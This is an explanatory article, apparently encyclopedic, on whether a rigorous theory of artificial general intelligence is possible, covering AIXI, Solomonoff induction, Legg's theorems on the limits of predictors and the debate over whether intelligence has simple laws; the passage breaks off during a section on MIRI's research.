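# Whether a rigorous theory of artificial general intelligence is attainable

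## What a rigorous theory of general intelligence would have to do

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most of the cognitive work that people can do, across domains. Researchers have come closer to such systems mainly by training large neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions to trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A computer tunes the parameters until the function performs well on a large body of data. Researchers did not derive the abilities of these networks from a theory beforehand, and they still have no accepted theory that explains them. Some researchers think this gap is temporary, like many that physics has closed. Others suspect that there are few exact truths about general intelligence to find.

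Whether a rigorous theory of AGI is attainable is a different question from whether AGI is attainable, because either could exist without the other. Evolution produced the human brain without a theory, and neuroscientists still have only a partial account of how it works. Alan Turing described the universal computer, a single device able to carry out any computation given suitable instructions, in 1936, twelve years before anyone ran a program on an electronic computer that stored its own instructions. A proof that no theory of intelligence is possible would therefore not prevent anyone from building AGI, and a perfect theory might describe a machine that is impractical to run.

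### Definition, guarantee and law

People who ask for a theory of intelligence may want a definition of ideal behaviour. Game theory defines it for chess by working backwards from finished games, counting a position as won if some move leaves the opponent in a lost one. This defines perfect play exactly for every position, although no computer has worked it out in full because there are far too many positions. The best-known counterpart in AI is AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that would need unlimited computing power.

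Engineers usually want a guarantee instead, meaning a proof about a system they can build. Coding theory has many such proofs. Richard Hamming's code of 1950 adds three check bits to every four bits of data, and if any one of the seven is flipped in transmission, the receiver can find and correct it. A comparable result in AI would be a theorem that a network trained in a specified way will keep its errors below a stated level.

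A law predicts measured behaviour quantitatively. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as an apple on a tree, so Newton's inverse-square law of gravity predicts that its acceleration is 1/3,600 of the apple's, or about 0.0027 metres per second squared. This matches the acceleration calculated from the Moon's orbit. Success with one kind of theory may not lead to success with the others; for example, the definition of perfect chess does not help predict how a particular club player will lose.

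### Rigor about performance

*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026), a philosophical paper by a Google DeepMind researcher, divides rigor into three forms. Conceptual rigor is clarity about basic terms. Epistemic rigor means establishing knowledge through proof, testable hypotheses, and controlled experiments. Operational rigor is the ability to build systems that reliably meet a performance standard. A definition of intelligence would belong to the conceptual form, while guarantees and laws would belong to the epistemic one. Nguyen finds modern deep learning strongest in operational rigor, which is possible without a definition, guarantees, or laws.

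Nguyen's most telling evidence is about prediction. Mathematics and code specify a neural network completely, so a theorist, unlike a physicist, has no gap to bridge between a model and a material object. But the network is hard to analyse because it nests many nonlinear functions inside one another, the data are noisy, and the error to be reduced is not a smooth bowl with a single lowest point. Researchers therefore tend to start from an experiment that works and explore around it, whereas a physicist might start from a prediction and test it. Nguyen allows two exceptions that apply beyond the cases they were drawn from. Theories of infinitely wide networks predict how the best training settings change with a network's size, and scaling laws predict a network's final error from its size, its data and the computing power used to train it. He also cites the 2026 proposal of a "learning mechanics",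 a physics-like theory of how networks train, as a sign of more to come.

Progress comes instead from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In medicine, ethics and practical constraints limit how often anyone can test a change. In AI, developers optimise the same score that measures the system, so it can improve quickly without anyone understanding it better. Nguyen writes that operational rigor here "is not derived from prior understanding; it substitutes for it." Benchmarks have known defects. In one well-known study, image classifiers recognised cows far more readily on grass than on a beach, so a good score on ordinary photographs had overstated their ability to recognise cows.

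Nguyen bases this ranking on his reading of the field and does not measure the three forms, so one could dispute its details. He also thinks the imbalance is specific to the present approach, since the statistical learning methods that preceded deep learning came with far more theory. Still, he thinks AGI may arrive without a rigorous theory if developers set up the right conditions and tests. He makes an exception for alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Alignment includes what a system must never do, even in situations that no test has covered, and good test scores are weak evidence of how it will behave in those situations. A rigorous theory might therefore be worth having even if developers can build AGI without one.

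### Neats and scruffies

The disagreement about whether to expect such a theory is older than deep learning, and its two sides are usually called "neats" and "scruffies". *who first used "scruffy" and "neat"?* (Engelson, Hirst and colleagues, 1996), an online discussion among AI researchers, traced the labels to a 1981 paper by Robert Abelson, who credited them to a colleague, Roger Schank. The neats wanted a few formal principles. *EP 4.4* (Wardrip-Fruin, 2008) names John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", as perhaps their clearest representative, since he hoped to reduce intelligent acts to axioms and logical relationships. According to *Pluralizing Logics*, a historian's summary of the period, neats prized soundness (the system derives only what follows from its premises) and completeness (it can derive everything that follows), whereas scruffies wanted systems that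 worked, even if the methods were messy. Schank's group at Yale built programs that rephrased newspaper reports and translated between languages. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist and critic of the field, objected, much as critics of deep learning do today, that Schank had not shown his scheme to be more than "a collection of heuristics that happen to work on specific classes of examples".

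Marvin Minsky of MIT made the general argument for the scruffy side in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* (1990), which criticised researchers for wanting to explain intelligence as physicists explain matter, from as few assumptions as possible. He thought biology was the better model, because the brain's functions come from thousands of specialised subsystems that evolution accumulated over hundreds of millions of years. Minsky also expected uniform neural networks to remain poor at reasoning, but networks now solve research-level mathematics problems. His point about the brain does not depend on that prediction. Aaron Sloman of the University of Birmingham remarked in the discussion among Engelson and colleagues that neural networks fit neither camp well, since they are designed with neat mathematics but behave in scruffy ways. Sloman added that there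 may be a neat theory of why working minds must be scruffy. Any mind that has to act quickly will store conclusions for later use, some of them will be wrong, and finding every inconsistency in a large store of beliefs takes too long.

### The mathematics behind the arguments

Sloman's phrase "takes too long" has an exact meaning in computer science, and the arguments for and against a theory of intelligence rely on several such exact ideas.

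Gradient descent is the usual way to train a network, which means choosing parameters that make a measure of error, the loss, small. Take a single parameter w and the loss (w − 3)². At w = 0 the slope is −6, so the loss falls as w grows. A downhill step of one tenth of the slope moves w to 0.6. The slope there is −4.8, so the next step moves w to 1.08, and further steps bring it closer to 3, where the loss is zero. For a network, a computer does this with all the parameters at once. Gradient descent is the main example of local search, which improves a candidate solution by small steps that each depend only on its immediate surroundings. If a loss curve has two valleys, small steps lead into the one downhill from the start, and the procedure can't determine whether the other is deeper.

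A problem is computable if some program always stops and answers every instance of it correctly. Testing whether a whole number is prime is computable, because a program can try every smaller divisor. A problem is undecidable if no such program exists. The standard example, which derives from Turing's 1936 paper, is whether a given program will ever stop. Suppose a program H could always answer this correctly. A programmer could then write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses H to find out whether that program stops when run on its own text, and does the opposite, looping forever if the answer is yes and stopping if it is no. When run on its own text, D would stop if and only if it did not stop. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist. The result rules out a single method that works for all programs, but for many individual programs the answer is obvious.

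Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 establishes a similar limit for proofs. For any consistent set of axioms that covers basic arithmetic and that a program could list, some true statement about whole numbers cannot be proved from those axioms. This follows from the halting problem. If the axioms were enough to prove every truth of the form "program p never stops", a computer could decide whether any program p stops by running it while searching through all possible proofs. Either p would stop or the search would find a proof that it never does. Since no method can decide this for every program, some program runs forever but cannot be proved to do so from the axioms. A stronger set of axioms may settle that case, but it will leave other true statements unproved.

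The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A million repetitions of "01" have very low complexity, and so do the first million digits of π, even though they look irregular. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, because there are too few short programs to produce most strings of that length. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every object, so a definition of intelligence that rests on it can be exact and still be impossible to evaluate.

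Many problems are computable in principle but seem to take far too long in practice. Suppose a bag can hold a limited weight, and there are 100 items to choose from, each with a weight and a value. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible selections, or about 10³⁰. Checking that a proposed selection fits and reaches a given value is quick, but finding one may take much longer. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows like a fixed power of the problem's size (n², say, rather than 2ⁿ). A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for solving it would yield a quick method for every problem in NP. The bag problem is NP-hard. Nearly all specialists believe that no quick method for it exists, but nobody has proved this.

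NP-hardness is a worst-case result, meaning that it concerns methods that must succeed on every possible input. A typical-case result concerns inputs drawn from a specified distribution, and the difference can be large. Quicksort, a common sorting method, splits a list around one of its elements and then sorts the two parts in the same way. If it always splits around the first element, it takes 499,500 comparisons to sort a list of 1,000 items that is already in order, but only about 11,000 on average for a list in random order. Both figures can be proved. A brain or a trained network faces only the inputs that its surroundings supply, so a worst-case impossibility result does not settle how well it will do on those. A typical-case result, however, is only as relevant as the distribution the theorist chose.

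### Whether "intelligence" is a technical term

"Hard" has a definition that supports proofs, but Keith Adams argues in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2026), an essay on Pebblebed's site, that "intelligence" does not. He holds that no concept in mathematics, information theory or computer science corresponds to the word in a way that would let anyone prove theorems about intelligence, compute bounds on it or test for its presence. The abbreviation AGI sounds more technical but is just as vague. He adds that the meaning of "intelligence" has kept shifting, because people stop applying the word to a mental process once somebody has systematised it. Compilers and heuristic search both once counted as AI. Adams's polemical aim is to discredit the fear that a superintelligent machine might destroy humanity, and he recommends arguing about hardness instead, since hard problems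 limit every solver, however clever.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published a formal definition of machine intelligence in 2007, and mathematicians have proved theorems about ideals of this sort, so the complaint is false if taken literally. The remaining worry is that a theorem holds only of the quantity in the definition, and it takes a separate argument to show that this quantity is what people mean by intelligence. Nguyen, who is more moderate than Adams on this point, thinks formal accounts are idealisations worth studying, but that "intelligence" does not function in AI as "mass" or "charge" does in physics. One published collection contains some 70 definitions of intelligence. Computational hardness is a poor replacement for intelligence in such a theory, because NP-hardness does not show that the particular problems an AI system meets are hard, and a limit that applies equally to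 all solvers does not distinguish clever solvers from stupid ones.

Psychologists measure something they call general intelligence. Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single underlying factor, g. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), such a factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in test scores. This is a statistical regularity, closer to a law than to a definition, and it may not hold for AI systems, because most of the evidence comes from people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI systems to combine superhuman ability in some domains with subhuman ability in others, and a single number would describe such a system badly.

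Other writers try to repair the definition. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) compares candidate definitions using the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's method of replacing vague everyday concepts with more exact and scientifically fruitful ones. In that comparison, defining intelligence as the ability to predict does very well on simplicity but has trouble accounting for creativity and learning. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) addresses the more awkward problem that human intelligence, in individuals and in civilisations, is the only general intelligence available for study. It keeps a property as a requirement only if a system without it would fail the working definition across some substantial class of domains. The test is sensible, but with only one example, a theorist has to imagine the system that lacks the property and judge whether it would fail.

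## AIXI and the proof that strong predictors cannot be simple

AIXI, introduced by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter in 2000, is the best-developed formal definition of ideal intelligence. It combines a theory of prediction from the 1960s with a rule for choosing actions. The same mathematics yields theorems about what no computable predictor can do, and these bear directly on whether there could be a simple theory of a machine that learns almost anything.

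### Solomonoff induction

Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction is about guessing the next bit of a sequence from the bits before it. His method assigns a weight of 2^(−L) to each program that would have output the bits seen so far, where L is the program's length in bits. Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) explains the weights with coin tosses. If a universal computer reads its program from a series of fair tosses, a particular program of length L turns up with probability 2^(−L). The total weight of the programs that output a sequence is therefore the probability that a randomly programmed computer would output it.

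Suppose only two programs fit the data, a 10-bit program that outputs 0 next and a 13-bit program that outputs 1. The first has 2³ = 8 times the weight of the second, so the method gives 0 a probability of 8/9. If the next bit is 1, the method discards the shorter program. In fact, infinitely many programs fit any finite data, and all of them contribute to the prediction.

The method learns quickly, and the proof is short for a sequence with no random element. The predictor guesses whichever bit has more weight behind it. The weights add up to at most 1 at the start. Whenever the guess is wrong, programs carrying at least half of the remaining weight drop out, so after k errors at most 2^(−k) is left. The program that generates the sequence never drops out, and if it is 100 bits long it keeps its weight of 2^(−100). The predictor can therefore make at most 100 errors, however long the sequence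 is. *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (Legg, Poland and Zeugmann, 2008) gives a similar bound for sequences that are partly random, comparing the learner's total error with the number of bits a teacher would need to tell it the truth.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, but the choice of language changes the error bound by at most a constant, because any program in one language will run in another with a translator of fixed length. Mathematicians call this result an invariance theorem.

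No computer can carry out the method in full, because it would have to determine which programs will eventually output the observed bits, and the halting problem rules that out. A computer can approach the weights from below by running more programs for longer, but it cannot determine how close it is. In *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), his doctoral thesis under Hutter, Shane Legg remarks that without this obstacle one might regard the philosophical problem of induction as solved.

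### The AIXI equation

Solomonoff's predictor only watches, whereas an agent's actions affect what happens next. In each cycle k, Hutter's agent performs an action aₖ, and the environment returns an observation oₖ and a numerical reward rₖ. The agent's lifetime ends with cycle m. AIXI chooses its action in cycle k by this rule, where the brackets after "argmax", "max" and Σ show what each of them ranges over:

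aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ(q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ) 2^(−length of q)

The equation is easiest to read from the right.

- U is a universal computer, and q is a program that describes a possible environment. The last sum collects every program that, given the actions a₁ to aₘ, outputs exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁ to oₘrₘ. It adds up their weights, as Solomonoff's method does, so programs that contradict the agent's past contribute nothing.
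- The square brackets hold the total reward from the present cycle to the last one.
- Each Σ over an observation and reward averages over what the environment might return, and each max picks the best action to take afterwards. The alternation is like looking ahead in chess, with the opponent's best reply replaced by a weighted average of possible replies.
- The argmax on the left selects the immediate action that leads to the highest total.

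Suppose AIXI has one cycle left and must choose between two levers. A 10-bit program fits its history and gives a reward of 0.2 for lever A and nothing for lever B. A 12-bit program also fits, but gives nothing for A and a reward of 1 for B. The shorter program has four times the weight, so A scores 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 and B scores 1 × 1 = 1. AIXI pulls lever B because the larger reward more than makes up for the longer program's lower weight.

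This definition is a considerable achievement because one line specifies what the agent should do after any history, apart from ties, in any environment that a program could simulate, such as a chess game or a chemistry laboratory. Legg and Hutter's 2007 measure of intelligence uses the same weights. It scores an agent by the reward it collects across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting more, and AIXI has the highest possible score. Legg defends the restriction to computable environments by arguing that no known law of physics is uncomputable. He adds that the no-free-lunch theorems do not apply because the weights are unequal. Those theorems show that no learner beats any other when all possible worlds count equally.

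AIXI is uncomputable because it uses Solomonoff's method, and planning would take too much computation even if that method were computable. With 10 possible actions and 10 possible responses in each cycle, there are 100²⁰, or 10⁴⁰, ways for the next 20 cycles to go. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter called AIXI "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm".

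Researchers have built scaled-down versions of AIXI. In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues replaced the set of all programs with simple statistical models that use only recent history, and sampled possible futures instead of examining them all. Their agent learned small games, including simplified poker and a version of Pac-Man in which it could see only part of the maze. These versions work by giving up the generality that made AIXI interesting. Legg's thesis had already described the practical methods derived from such theories as "a mere shadow" of the originals.

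### The claim that AI had become a formal science

Jürgen Schmidhuber of IDSIA, the Swiss institute where much of this work took place, thought the theory marked a turning point for the field, writing in *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (Schmidhuber, 2007) that AI theory had "finally become a full-fledged formal science". He described two convincing ways to do AI research: build a machine that solves a previously unsolved problem, no matter how, or prove that an algorithm is optimal for an important class of problems. He argued that better heuristics soon replace old ones, whereas theorems last for ever. He expected heuristics to remain useful but thought optimality theorems were quickly gaining importance.

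Schmidhuber also pointed to theorems about computable methods. One of Hutter's algorithms solves any well-defined problem almost as fast as the best possible program for it, apart from an added constant that does not depend on the size of the problem. The algorithm searches for proofs that candidate programs are correct and fast. Schmidhuber acknowledged that the constant can be enormous. More practically, his 2003 paper *The New AI* reported a general problem solver that learned to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle for any number of disks.

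Events since then have favoured the first way of doing research. Schmidhuber's example of an unsolved problem was beating the best human player at Go. Within about a decade, DeepMind, a company that Legg co-founded, did so with trained neural networks. No optimality theorem predicted that this would work. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the theory of AIXI as today's best understanding of machine intelligence in the limit, but not as the main driver of modern AI.

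The mathematics also had a gap. Schmidhuber cited Hutter's proof that AIXI-style agents are "self-optimising", meaning that their average reward approaches that of an agent that knew its environment from the start. The proof applies only to classes of environments where some single agent can achieve this in every environment, and the class of all computable environments is not one of them. For example, suppose one environment has two doors, the left leading to permanent reward and the right to no reward ever, and a second environment has the doors reversed. An agent that starts without knowing which environment it is in will get no reward in one of the two.

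### What a badly chosen language does to AIXI

The choice of programming language, or, equivalently, universal machine, does little harm to Solomonoff's predictor, but Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that it can ruin AIXI. They take any computable policy, however foolish, such as always pulling the left lever. They then construct an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy and gives no further reward once the agent departs from it, an outcome they call "hell". Finally, they choose a language in which the program for this environment is very short.

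Suppose rewards average between 0 and 1, and the language gives the threatening environment 100 times the weight of the ordinary mixture of all environments. Departing from the policy is then worth at most 1/101, or about 0.0099, because AIXI sees only one chance in 101 of escaping hell. AIXI therefore follows the policy if it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. Experience doesn't correct the mistake, because the two hypotheses make identical predictions while AIXI obeys. The ratio stays at 100 to 1, and AIXI never departs from the policy to find out which hypothesis is true.

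As a result, in a task that rewards each correctly predicted bit, AIXI can get stuck with a policy that is right one time in three, although coin tosses would be right half the time. Leike and Hutter showed, under the heading "Some AIXIs are Stupid", that the intelligence of an AIXI built in one language can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score when measured in another. There is also a language in which an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum. Hutter had earlier proved that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. He and Leike showed that this result does not distinguish AIXI, because it holds for every agent. For any agent, some environment rewards exactly the choices that agent makes.

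The objection that nobody would choose such a language seems reasonable, since in an ordinary language the threatening environment would begin with a small weight, and an equally short program would reward the same departure instead of punishing it. But no one has turned this objection into a theorem. Markus Müller tried to identify natural universal machines by considering how easily they simulate one another, but failed because the averaging procedure he relied on has no stable answer. Requiring that a language translate easily into some trusted one would only move the problem to the choice of the trusted one. It might not exclude much either, since the rigged language in the example above needs at most seven extra bits to run any program written in the original.

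The difficulty comes from exploration. A passive predictor sees the next bit whatever it guessed, whereas an agent learns only about the consequences of what it does. AIXI does learn to predict the results of its own behaviour, and agents of its type do well in environments where no mistake is permanent, if they look far enough ahead. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that researchers had conjectured that AIXI would eventually act optimally in every computable environment. The bad priors refute this, but adding exploration helps. In Thompson sampling, for example, the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current weight and acts for a while as if it were true. Leike and Hutter doubted that the resulting guarantees were the right ones. An agent can come to act optimally by falling into a trap where all actions are equally bad, and exploring enough to satisfy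 the guarantee may mean taking actions it already considers very likely to be disastrous.

AIXI is therefore precisely defined only once someone has chosen a programming language, and the theory does not determine which one to choose. A definition of ideal behaviour should distinguish good agents from bad ones without such an arbitrary choice.

### Recent work on universal AI

The theory is still developing, and Hutter and colleagues published a textbook on it in 2024. Much of the new work concerns assumptions built into the original equation. *From AGI to ASI* stresses that AIXI can represent only computable environments but is itself uncomputable. It therefore cannot represent a world that contains itself or another AIXI. This is a serious omission, because real agents run on computers that their own actions can damage, and they deal with other agents of similar ability.

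*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces AIXI's reward signal with a utility function over whole histories, and proves that an optimal policy exists whenever that function is continuous. Some programs stop producing output, so the weights behind "next bit 0" and "next bit 1" add up to less than the weight behind the sequence so far. The paper examines interpreting the missing weight as the chance that the agent dies. It also tries the Choquet integral, a way of averaging that does not need probabilities to add up to one. The resulting values are slightly easier to compute than ordinary expected utilities, though still far from computable in practice.

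### A sequence to defeat any predictor

Legg proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that no computable method of prediction is nearly as general and nearly as simple as the uncomputable ideal. He defined a predictor as any program that takes a finite string of bits and outputs a guess at the next one. The program must finish in finite time, but there is no limit on how much time, memory or data it may use. It learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many errors, however late the last one comes. Legg considered only computable sequences, since a program cannot reasonably be expected to predict the others.

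Every computable predictor fails at every step on some computable sequence. Running the predictor on the bits so far and taking the opposite of its guess gives the next bit of that sequence. For example, one simple predictor guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, and guesses 0 when there is a tie. It starts with a tie, so it guesses 0 and the first bit is 1. Now 1 is more common, so it guesses 1 and the second bit is 0. This restores the tie, so the sequence repeats 1, 0 forever and the predictor is wrong each time.

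That sequence is easy to predict. A better predictor, which repeats the bit from two places back and guesses 0 when there is none, predicts 1, 0, 1, 0 correctly after a single error. But the same construction produces a sequence that this predictor always gets wrong, which begins 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0. The construction produces such a sequence for any predictor, including one with billions of parameters.

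Randomising the predictor does not avoid the problem. A program can estimate which bit the predictor is less likely to guess and output that one, which keeps the predictor's chance of being right from rising significantly above one half. Solomonoff's method avoids the problem, but only because it is uncomputable. A program would have to run the method to generate the sequence that defeats it, and no program can do so, so that sequence lies outside the class of computable sequences.

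### Why a strong predictor must be complex

The program for the defeating sequence consists of the predictor plus a few instructions for flipping its predictions, so the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity is at most that of the predictor plus a constant c. Suppose a predictor p learns every sequence with complexity up to n. Since p does not learn its own defeating sequence, that sequence must have complexity greater than n, and p must therefore have complexity greater than n − c. For example, a predictor that learns every sequence with complexity up to a million bits must itself contain roughly a million bits of information.

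The predictor must be complex because it has to learn every sequence up to that level of complexity. Even a trivial predictor that always guesses 0 learns some extremely complex sequences, such as a million random bits followed by endless zeros.

Legg also showed that the bound is nearly exact, because a predictor of about the required size exists. Some programs of up to n bits produce output forever, and the rest eventually stop. The predictor stores h, the number that never stop producing output. After seeing k bits, it runs all the programs in parallel until h of them have each output k + 1 bits, then copies the next bit from one that agrees with the data. Once k is large enough, only the endless programs can output that many bits, and eventually only those producing the right sequence still agree with the data. Storing h takes about n + 2 log₂ n bits, or some 1,020 when n is 1,000. But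 no program can compute h for every n, because doing so would solve the halting problem. The predictor's extra complexity is information about which programs produce output forever, which it cannot learn from its data.

This result also applies to theories. If an engineer could build a predictor from a theory, the theory is in effect a description of that predictor, so it must contain as much information. Solomonoff's theory is short because it defines ideal prediction without supplying a program that achieves it.

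### The point beyond which proof fails

A long theory might still be a good one, and the theorem about complexity would allow a theory the length of a textbook to describe a very powerful predictor. A thousand bits is only 125 characters of ordinary computer text, and a 300-page textbook holds several million bits. Legg's last theorem is a more serious obstacle to a theory, because it limits what anyone could prove about such a predictor.

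Fix a formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules of proof, that proves no false statements about predictors. Choose a number n and write this short program:

1. List all the proofs in the system, one after another.
2. Stop at the first proof of a statement of the form "p learns every sequence of complexity up to n".
3. Output p.

Only the number n changes from one program to the next. The axioms, rules and search instructions take a fixed number of bits, A, and writing down n takes about 2 log₂ n more. If the search succeeds, the program outputs p, so the complexity of p is at most A + 2 log₂ n. But p does learn all those sequences, so its complexity must be greater than n − c. Both can hold only if n is less than A + c + 2 log₂ n. If A + c is 900 bits, for example, this is impossible from about n = 920 onward. The search then never succeeds, so the system contains no such proof for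 any predictor, although predictors with this power exist.

The recipe built around h helps explain this. An engineer could write out one version of that predictor for every possible value of h, and exactly one value would be correct. Beyond the limit, however, the engineer could not prove from the axioms that any version has the required power. Legg estimated that for reasonable choices of axioms and programming language, the limit is on the order of 1,000 bits. Adding axioms raises the limit but never removes it. He concluded that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental, and that the same holds for agents, since an agent has to predict the results of its actions.

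### Guarantees that survive

Legg's theorems concern predictors that are guaranteed to learn every sequence up to a given complexity, including sequences that nobody will ever meet. This is a worst-case requirement in the sense of the previous section, and an unusually strict one. The guarantee is also unusually lenient about running time, which it ignores for both the predictor and the program that generates the sequence.

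A complex predictor is needed only for sequences that take a very long time to generate. Legg proved that one small, fixed predictor learns every sequence for which some program outputs the nth bit within 2ⁿ steps, for all large n. After n bits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each and predicts the next bit given by the first one that agrees with the data. A machine performing 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 40,000 years for 2¹⁰⁰ steps, so no practical process is likely to produce the hundredth bit of a sequence that exceeds this limit, let alone the thousandth.

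A simple universal predictor for all practically computable sequences thus exists, but it is too slow to use, since it would need around 10³⁰ steps by the fiftieth bit. If the predictor must also be fast, the first theorem applies again, because flipping each of its guesses generates a sequence that defeats it, and this takes hardly longer than running the predictor. Practical learners are therefore limited more by efficiency than by a lack of simple descriptions, and Legg's theorems do not establish how well an efficient learner could do on the sequences that actually occur.

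Weaker guarantees also survive, and Legg and colleagues give two of them in the paper that restates the negative results. The Bayesian bound on total error holds for any list of hypotheses that includes the true one. For 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses, the total expected error over all time, measured by their distance between predicted and true probabilities, is at most the natural logarithm of 1,000, or about 6.9. The guarantee is probabilistic and may fail badly if the list omits the true hypothesis.

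The other guarantee makes no assumption about the data. It limits how many more errors the learner makes than the best of a panel of "experts", which may be any prediction rules, but it does not show that the learner will predict well. A standard method follows experts at random, favouring those with good records. With 1,000 experts and a million predictions, its expected number of errors exceeds the best expert's by fewer than 1,900. This does not contradict Legg's proof, because on a sequence built to defeat the method, it will be wrong about half the time, and the guarantee then implies that the best expert was also wrong nearly half the time.

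A rigorous theory can therefore offer guarantees for computable learners if it restricts the data or settles for relative performance. Legg thought the way forward was to restrict both the predictors and the programs that generate the sequences, and to ask how quickly learning happens, though he expected this analysis to be much harder. His results also do not rule out laws about averages, like those a physicist uses to predict how a gas behaves without proving anything about every possible arrangement of its molecules.

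### How correct theorems misled people

*Paradigms for computation*, an essay from the rationalist community, examines why rigorous results have so often been a poor guide to what AI could do. Its main example is Gödel's incompleteness theorem. John Lucas and Roger Penrose argued from it that human mathematical understanding cannot be a computation, and others concluded that computers would never do creative mathematics. The theorem is correct, but the essay attributes these mistaken conclusions to the accompanying picture of a computer as a fixed program that works in isolation and must never be wrong. People choose axioms partly by learning about the world, and a computer with a rich stream of data can learn too. The essay suggests that logicians neglected learning, and particularly algorithms that sometimes fail.

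This is too sweeping as history. Alan Turing pointed out in a 1947 lecture that such theorems concern machines that never make mistakes, and do not limit the intelligence of a machine that might make them. In the 1970s the logician Michael Rabin helped develop fast tests for prime numbers that have a small chance of error. But the point about inference is sound. A theorem can be true while its model of a machine leaves out the feature that matters, and rechecking the proof will not reveal the omission.

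The essay applies the same reasoning to Legg. It accepts that his result essentially rules out a simple, general and powerful learner that starts work with no prior data. Large language models avoid this obstacle because they are trained before anyone uses them. A fairly short training program reads an enormous body of text and produces an extremely complicated predictor. The essay says there is no hard division between an algorithm and its input, provided that whoever constructs the defeating sequence cannot see the training data. In an extreme case, a very simple program could read the first part of its input as the description of another learning algorithm and then run that algorithm, however complex it was.

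This does not refute any of Legg's theorems. For any trained network, treated as a fixed program, there is still a sequence that it predicts wrongly at every step. But constructing that sequence requires a copy of the network, and ordinary text and images do not come from a process designed to contradict it. The powerful predictors that people have built are also consistent with the theorem on complexity, since they contain vast amounts of information, nearly all of it derived from data.

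The essay expresses some hope for theorems about how training finds networks that generalise, meaning that they perform well on new data, but much less for understanding a trained network itself. AI has always relied on heuristics, and training automates the search for them. The essay argues that there is no reason to expect every heuristic that works to do so for an intelligible reason, and that a search over such heuristics is probably no easier to explain than the heuristics themselves. Legg's proofs give this view some support by showing that certain powerful predictors have properties no one can prove, but they do not show that the networks people train are among those predictors. A commenter on the essay objected that the Turing machine is only one of many ways to understand computation, so its failure to explain neural networks is weak evidence that every other approach will fail.

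## The dispute over whether intelligence has simple laws

Legg's theorems limit what anyone can prove about very powerful predictors, but they leave open whether the intelligence of people and practical machines follows simple principles. AI safety researchers have argued about this for years because the answer affects whether anyone could show beforehand that an advanced AI system is safe.

### The intelligibility of intelligence

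*How Intelligible is Intelligence?* (Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár, 2010) defines the "intelligibility of intelligence" as the extent to which a few simple principles, like those of physics, are enough to yield efficient general-purpose algorithms for thinking. The paper came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studied the mathematics of AI safety. It places John McCarthy at the most intelligible extreme. He joked that human-level AI might take 1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 Manhattan Projects, with the breakthroughs coming before the project. It places the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby at the other extreme, because they saw the mind as a Swiss army knife of tools that evolved for particular problems.

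Several forecasts depend on which side is right. If intelligence has simple laws, human-level AI should come from a conceptual breakthrough, probably with little warning, and people might be able to design it transparently enough to show that it is safe. If it doesn't, progress should be gradual and rely on black-box systems too complicated to prove safe.

To judge whether intelligence has simple laws, Salamon and colleagues asked how much design work it seems to need. An engineer can speed up a parallel computer by adding copies of the same circuit, but no simple edit turns the first half of the Manhattan phone book into the second. Brain size correlates with intelligence among humans, among rats and across species, which suggests that brains, like the computer, can be improved by adding more of the same parts. Complex learning also evolved separately in cephalopods (the group that includes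 octopuses), crows, parrots, elephants and primates, which suggests that it is fairly easy to reach from a simple nervous system. On the other hand, people see and navigate very well but struggle with long mental arithmetic, as one would expect if intelligence were a set of special tools. The history of AI gave mixed evidence, since it included both general inventions and special tricks, such as Google's method for ranking web pages. The paper concluded that the evidence weakly favoured intelligibility.

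Outcomes that the paper expected to occur together have since occurred separately. Developers have made neural networks far more capable largely by enlarging them and training them on more data, much as an engineer adds circuits to a computer. Yet the networks are black boxes, which the paper expected only if intelligence was unintelligible. Its concept of intelligibility combined a simple recipe for producing intelligence with a simple explanation of how the resulting system works, but one can exist without the other. The evidence about brain size and evolution bears mainly on whether there is a simple recipe.

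### Rockets without Newton

MIRI's researchers hoped for a theory of rational agency, an account of how an agent should form beliefs and make decisions even when its computing power is limited and it is part of the world it reasons about. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, defended this work in a 2018 dialogue set in a world where engineers have built aircraft and rockets by trial and error, but nobody has discovered calculus or Newton's laws. One character wants to get on with flying to the Moon. The other, a mathematician, replies that nobody yet understands how to aim a rocket at the Moon even in principle, so she is studying how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth forever.

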